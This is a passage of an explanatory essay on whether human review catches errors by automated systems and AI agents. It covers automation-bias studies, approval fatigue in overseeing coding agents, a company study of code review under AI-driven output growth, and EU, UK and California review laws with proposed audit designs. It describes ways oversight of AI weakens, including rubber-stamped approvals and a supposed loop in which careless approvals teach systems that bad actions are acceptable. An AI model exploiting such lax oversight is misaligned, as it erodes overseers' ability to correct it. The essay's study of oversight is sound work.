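People may also accept a program's mistakes when they have no incentive to. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to watch a set of gauges during a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that was reliable but not perfect. These students noticed 59% of the problems the aid failed to report, compared with 97% for students without it. They followed the aid's wrong instructions about 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted it and they knew the gauges were accurate. In related work, professional pilots in a simulator shut down an engine after a false fire warning, though their other instruments showed nothing wrong.

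Wrong suggestions also mislead medical specialists, including many experienced ones, though experience helps. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that appeared to come from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, these figures were 82% and 46%.

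In a further study, published in 2000, Skitka and colleagues found that participants missed problems the machine didn't report because their attention lapsed. They followed its wrong instructions because they didn't check the other evidence or believed the machine was more likely to be right. Both errors became less common when participants expected to have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. A reviewer whose manager asks only about speed doesn't have this incentive to check.

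People are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its answer before forming their own, according to earlier research summarised in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026). In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, making people decide first, or wait for the system's answer, reduced their reliance on wrong answers more than showing them the system's explanations did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most, so an employer who chooses software by how much staff like it may pick a less effective design.

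In other experiments, people relied on programs too little. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey showed in 2015 that people who had watched a forecasting model make mistakes became less willing to use it, even if they had also seen it outperform a person. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists predictions from an AI system that was more accurate than most of them. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, and on average their diagnoses did not improve.

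These results are compatible with the experiments on automation bias, because people judge a program by the evidence they have. Allegheny County's hotline workers had reason to resist faulty scores, whereas a radiologist looking at an ambiguous shadow has little reason to reject a confident suggestion. People can also stop trusting a program that is usually right after they see it make mistakes. Staff in the same office may therefore accept errors they can't see and override good recommendations that look odd.

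### Overseeing AI agents

AI agents add to the reviewer's work because they take many steps before they produce a result, any of which may be wrong. An agent that writes software may read files, choose tools, run commands and change code in several places within minutes. It may also ask for permission repeatedly. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to the requests they approve.

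Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing a system erodes the abilities that oversight needs. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that as automation takes over more of a job, the operator gets less practice and knows less about the current situation, yet must still step in when something unusual happens. A programmer who lets an agent write most of her code may gradually lose the ability to spot its errors, and a beginner may never develop that ability. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop in which developers train later systems on users' approvals, and careless approvals teach those systems that bad actions are acceptable.

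This is a position paper, and much of the evidence it cites comes from other kinds of work or from short experiments. Some direct evidence comes from a 2025 medical study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues. They reported that after four Polish clinics introduced AI assistance for colonoscopies, doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22% of patients, down from 28% before. Their workload and patients may also have changed, so the comparison does not prove that the doctors lost skill. It is also unclear whether programmers who direct agents lose the relevant ability, since they now get more practice at specifying tasks and judging results.

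Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu asked 17 experienced developers how they supervise software agents (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026). Most of them rarely watched an agent while it worked. They put more effort into restricting it beforehand, working out a plan with it and dividing the task into small parts. Small tasks leave less room for error and finish quickly, which may partly explain why the developers rarely watched.

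Once the agent had finished, many developers judged its work by proxies. They assumed that the agent had followed its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests, although the maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of such code. Developers found the agent's code harder to understand than their own, and they had to review it again after each correction because the agent might have changed something else. One participant still read and approved every line because his colleagues relied on him to know what the code did. Another let the agent "run wild" on demonstrations that nobody would use for real work, where checking less was reasonable because little was at stake.

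The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the participants worked at the same company as the researchers. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe the study as exploratory. It identifies shortcuts that experienced users take but can't show how common the shortcuts are or how many errors they let through.

### When one company doubled its output of code

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured what happened to review when a software company produced much more code. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before someone merges it. The study used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

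Among the 564 developers with enough data, average monthly pull requests rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI tools may not account for all of this increase. In the researchers' main estimate, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month, using AI raised output 1.46-fold. The company's total output grew 3.1-fold, partly because more people contributed, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

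| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a comment written by a person | About 39% | About 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | About 19% | About 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

He et al. call a review substantive if it includes a comment, but comments are themselves a proxy for careful review. A reviewer may read a change closely and find nothing to say, or glance at it and leave a remark about spelling. Still, the typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. This suggests people had little capacity left for closer review.

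Output grew so much that the number of pull requests with a human comment probably rose too. The increase was about two-thirds if the shares and the volume start from the same baseline. The number with no human review rose about ninefold.

The company's code quality does not seem to have dropped suddenly. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging a change written with AI, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code than to open a new feature there. The researchers describe the merge rate as essentially flat, though it fell from 91% to 85%.

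The company may have been reviewing too much before. Many changes are simple, and if reviewers had rarely found serious defects in them, automated checks could replace their work, saving time and missing few serious defects. Reviewers could then keep their detailed comments for difficult changes. The doubling also appears to reflect real work, since pull requests became larger and developers produced more new features and fixes.

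The less favourable interpretation is that the company stopped noticing some of its errors. A high merge rate is weak evidence of quality if reviewers have become more lenient. A revert happens only after someone discovers a problem and decides to undo the change, so reverts could fall because people are paying less attention, even if defects do not. The measures also don't detect code that works today but will be hard to change next year. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold at the level of AI use in April 2026, compared with a 1.8-fold rise in all pull requests. The researchers had no records linking fixes to the original defects, so the extra fixes may have repaired old faults or new ones.

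Studies of public code also disagree about how closely people review AI-written changes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects at 224 organisations and found that reviewers left fewer comments per thousand lines on all kinds of code. The review rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes made with AI than for others, but weighting the results by contributor removed the gap. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged changes that a person and an AI system wrote together received no review or comment from anyone else. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found instead that changes from four of five agents drew more comments than those written by people, although projects merged the agents' changes faster. Comments are an uncertain sign of human attention, since bots wrote about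 half of them at the company that He and colleagues studied.

The company could test the two readings of its results with a blind review of a random sample of the silent approvals, alongside some changes that had received detailed comments. If the silent approvals contained no more defects than the others, after adjusting for the difficulty of each change, the lighter review would have done little harm.

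## Legal rules and review designs, judged by the evidence

An employer can reward fast approvals and still comply with a law that requires only a human decision. Some laws also require that the person have the power to change the outcome, which is closer to substantive review. The table compares the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and AI Act, the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and SB 1120, a California law on health insurance.

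| Law | What the person must be able to do | When the person must act |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Change the decision, according to regulators' guidance | Before the decision, or on request where an exception applies |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Override or stop the system | At no fixed point, except for biometric identification |
| UK Act | Have "meaningful" involvement, which the Act does not define | Before the decision for some sensitive data, otherwise on request |
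| SB 1120 | Judge medical need from the patient's records | Before an insurer denies, delays or changes care |

None of these provisions requires an institution to measure whether its reviewers make decisions more accurate.

### What the laws require

Article 22 of the GDPR bans decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, unless a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result. If "solely" is read literally, any human involvement might take a decision outside the ban. European data protection authorities therefore advise that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

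In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, made the ban harder to avoid. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked the German credit agency SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods, but withheld the details as trade secrets and said that lenders made the actual decisions. Had the court accepted this argument, nobody would have had to explain the score to her, because lenders generally don't have those details. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

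Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, notes that the court relied on the German judges' description, in which a low score almost always led to refusal. The court set no threshold for lenders who depart from the score more often. Its test also concerns the score's influence on the decision, not its accuracy, so it treats a lender that follows an accurate score for good reasons the same as one that never looks at the file.

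The AI Act's oversight rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many that assess people for benefits, credit or jobs. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, override any output and stop the system. *Article 26*, in a Commission copy that predates amendments made in July 2026, requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Under these rules, overseers must be able to change outcomes, but the rules don't mention time for review and mostly don't require anyone to examine a particular case. An office might comply by appointing one well-trained supervisor who can shut down a program that stops thousands of payments a week.

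*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the Act's focus on developers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. A developer can add an on-screen warning, but the employer decides how long an officer has to review each case.

Nobody can judge these rules by their results yet. *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, gave their start date as 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them less than a week before then. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The Act also excludes software that only applies rules people wrote, so it probably would not cover the benefit office's missing-flight rule, though the GDPR would.

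The UK has moved the other way. Since February 2026, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has allowed most automated decisions, provided that the people affected are informed and can state their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain mainly for sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the new regime as a change from a general ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. The Public Law Project's *written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* objected that people would lose their right to meaningful human involvement in decisions outside the tighter limits.

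The Act treats a decision as automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement", and lets a minister specify, with parliament's approval, which arrangements qualify. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on human review under UK law, advises that review be timely, competent and more than a token gesture. The intelligence services face a weaker test, which requires only that someone has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision, even if that person never uses it.

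The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) is the most specific about what a reviewer must do. An insurer's software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a doctor or another competent licensed professional may do so, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The law took effect on 1 January 2025, according to Proskauer's *This New Year, California Imposes Guardrails on the Use of AI*.

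A doctor who judged medical necessity in 1.2 seconds could hardly meet this standard. But SB 1120 sets no minimum review time and does not prohibit targets that reward reviewers for agreeing with the software. It also would not have changed who signed the Medicare Advantage denials, because federal law governs those plans and the insurers say doctors already signed them.

### The risk of false assurance

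Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that oversight rules can make faulty systems look safe. Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and manuals on the use of algorithms, mostly by governments. Of these, 20 restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress that staff keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. All 41 assume that people can catch a program's mistakes, but Green finds that most research contradicts this. For example, London police who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct at three times the true rate. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

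Green also argues that institutions use the reviewer to defend the system. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin accepted risk scores in criminal sentencing because judges remained free to decide how much weight to give them. If a judge then follows a bad score, people can blame the judge instead of the company that sold the system or the agency that adopted it. Green wants agencies to justify each system in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to get public approval before using it.

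The evidence on reviewers is arguably more mixed than Green's claim suggests. Lenders in the slider trial reduced late payments, and Senegal's tax inspectors outperformed a formula. Allegheny County's hotline workers resisted many miscalculated scores, which Green acknowledges as an exception. These people had information that the programs lacked. Green's claim is stronger for reviewers who see only what the program has already used.

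A second reply is that reviewers who often make mistakes can still improve on the program alone, as in the two-filter model. Green does not want algorithms to make decisions alone, so the disagreement is mainly about whether adding a reviewer is enough to justify a system that would otherwise be unacceptable.

Green warned that any token human involvement might satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions. Since 2021, the SCHUFA ruling and the UK's "meaningful" test have made that harder. But neither gives offices a way to recognise meaningful review, a gap Green also criticised.

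The claim about legitimacy rests on what officials and courts wrote. They defended these systems by citing human discretion, but that does not show they would have rejected the systems without it. Green's remedy also needs the kind of evidence Green demands of others. A board approved the expansion of Britain's Child Benefit checks without knowing that staff were about to move the payroll check, so approval by an institution can fail too.

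### Six review designs

Requiring human review does not settle when the review happens, which cases it covers or how to tell whether it works. The evidence for particular review designs varies widely.

| Design | How far anyone has tested it |
|---|---|
| Check before harm takes effect | In use; before-and-after evidence only |
| People decide uncertain or high-stakes cases | Retail trials of which overrides to allow; little direct evidence from public offices |
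| Random audits | Long in use to measure errors; effect on later decisions unclear |
| Reasons shown to the reviewer | Laboratory experiments |
| Second measure that nobody optimises | AI experiments and studies of stored data |
| Cap on volume until error rates are known | In use; no controlled comparison |

### A check before harm takes effect

An office can keep paying a flagged recipient until someone has checked the case or the recipient has had time to reply, so that people flagged by mistake don't lose income. HMRC now does this for Child Benefit, but it made several other changes at the same time, so the effect of waiting is hard to isolate.

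Suppose the benefit office pays £100 a month and flags 1,000 people, of whom 700 have emigrated and are no longer entitled to the money. Waiting a month before stopping payments costs £70,000 in payments to emigrants and spares 300 residents a month without their allowance. The office would eventually repay those residents, so the gain from waiting is that they avoid missed rent, debt and worry. Waiting is worthwhile if sparing one resident that month is worth more than about £233, or £117 if the office later recovers half of the money from emigrants.

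The same design can do harm when someone is asking for something new, because keeping things as they are leaves a patient without care while he waits for approval. SB 1120 therefore treats the two situations differently. An insurer can't end care already under way until the treating doctor has agreed to a suitable care plan. For new requests, it generally has five working days to decide once it has the necessary information, or 72 hours if the case is urgent.

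### People for uncertain or high-stakes cases

A program can decide the clear cases and pass the uncertain ones to staff. This saves time, but it assumes that people do better on the uncertain cases. They did for obscure firms in the slider trial but not for complex car loans, so it makes more sense to send people the cases where they can find out something new. The program can't pick out all of these, since nothing in the ferry passenger's record marks her case as doubtful.

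An office can also choose which cases to review by how much harm a mistake would do, because the more harm a wrong action does, the lower the error rate at which review is worthwhile.

Article 14 applies this idea to biometric identification, such as matching a face to a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Suppose each reviewer accepts 30% of false matches and rejects 5% of true ones. If their errors are independent, together they accept 9% of false matches and reject almost 10% of true ones, with twice the work. If both see the same misleading resemblance, the second reviewer adds little. Lawmakers can exempt police and border authorities where they consider the rule disproportionate, although Green's example of people trusting false matches came from the police.

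### Random audits

An office that checks a random sample of unreviewed decisions can estimate how many of the others are wrong. Suppose its program has stopped 50,000 payments without review. Investigators choose 400 at random, examine each from scratch, and find that 40 were wrong. The estimated error rate *p* is 10%, and with *n* cases the approximate 95% interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 0.10 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{400}} = 0.10 \pm 0.029$$

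or about 7% to 13%. If the office repeated the audit many times, about 95% of the intervals it calculated this way would contain the true rate. For all 50,000 payments, the result implies between about 3,500 and 6,500 wrong stops. An office that had promised to keep errors below 5% would know that it had a problem.

The precision depends on the number of cases in the sample and hardly at all on the total, so a sample of 400 would be almost as precise for five million payments. Narrowing the margin of error from three percentage points to one and a half takes about 1,540 cases, and narrowing it to one point takes about 3,460. If an investigation takes three hours, the first audit needs 1,200 hours of work, or about six weeks for six full-time investigators.

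Waiting for appeals costs less than an audit, but the overturn rate measures errors only among the decisions people appeal. Suppose that exactly 5,000 of the 50,000 stops are wrong, and that 20% of the people wrongly stopped and 2% of the others appeal. A panel that makes no mistakes upholds 1,000 of the 1,900 appeals, an overturn rate of 53%. The same formula gives an interval of about 50% to 55%, which is narrower than the audit's but far from the true error rate of 10%. More appeals would narrow it further without moving it towards 10%. Appeals also arrive only after people have lost money, whereas an audit can begin with the first week's decisions.

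A random sample can mislead too if investigators can't settle every case. Suppose they find 40 wrong stops among the 400 people sampled but never reach another 60. If they count those 60 stops as correct, they will report that 10% were wrong, but the share in the sample could be as high as 25%. Following up with those 60 people would improve the estimate more than adding several hundred new cases.

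Small samples also miss rare errors. A fault that affects one case in 10,000 has only about a 4% chance of appearing in a sample of 400. Even if the investigators find no errors, the true rate could be as high as about 0.75%. Appeals expose rare faults better, because one well-documented complaint can reveal a problem that a sample would probably miss.

The American tax authority's random audits and the health inspector general's sample of insurance denials show that public bodies can measure errors that appeals or targeted checks could not. They don't show how much later decisions improved, which depends on how managers use the results.

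### Reasons shown to the reviewer

A useful reason for a flag identifies the evidence behind it and the data the program did not have. An officer who reads "No return flight on record; ferry and train journeys not included" knows what to ask the recipient. An officer who reads "High risk: 87%" can only look for something suspicious, as Dutch officials did with childcare claims.

The program's reasons can also draw attention away from everything else, as UnitedHealthcare's model may have done. An office could guard against this by asking the officer to record her view of the file before she sees those reasons. This would take longer, but in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, deciding first helped people more than explanations did.

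SB 1120 also requires insurers to explain the clinical grounds for a denial in writing to the patient and the treating doctor. The doctor's copy must include a direct telephone number for the professional responsible, so the doctor can supply facts that the insurer lacks. Companies may resist such disclosure, as SCHUFA did when it cited trade secrets.

### A second measure that nobody optimises

An office can check its main measure against audit results, much as the AI researchers used their second scores, if it does not use those results to train the program or set managers' bonuses.

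The second measure is most useful when applied to only the cases that a change adds. Suppose the benefit office shortens its limit from eight weeks abroad to six, and the number of stopped payments rises from 1,000 to 1,500, so its main measure improves by half. An audit finds that 30% of the original stops were wrong, but 80% of the additional 500 were. The change therefore caught 100 more emigrants but wrongly cut off 400 more residents. Across all 1,500 stops the error rate is 47%, well below the rate among the stops that the change added.

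Collecting a second measure costs money, and someone must have the authority to act when it conflicts with the first. The evidence is stronger for finding failures than for fixing them. For example, Obermeyer and colleagues reported a large improvement, but it came from a test on stored data.

### Caps on case volume

The number of decisions an office makes before it learns the first results is its weekly volume multiplied by the number of weeks each result takes. Suppose results take eight weeks and 10% of decisions are wrong. At 5,000 cases a week, the office decides 40,000 people's cases before the first results arrive, 4,000 of them wrongly. With a cap of 50 a week, it decides 400, 40 of them wrongly. The cap reduces harm without making any single decision more accurate.

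The office also learns more slowly. At 50 cases a week, it needs eight weeks to open 400 and another eight to get the last results. If the scheme would save £1 million a week at full volume, the office gives up almost £16 million over those 16 weeks. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how likely the program is to fail, which the office doesn't yet know.

HMRC restarted its Child Benefit checks at 50 a week, and its first rollout shows that a cap also needs rules for when to raise and lower it. The office should wait to raise the cap until it has settled nearly all of the first cases, because those that close early may be unusually easy. It should return to a low cap whenever it changes the data, the staff or the order of the checks, since the old error rate may not hold for the new process.
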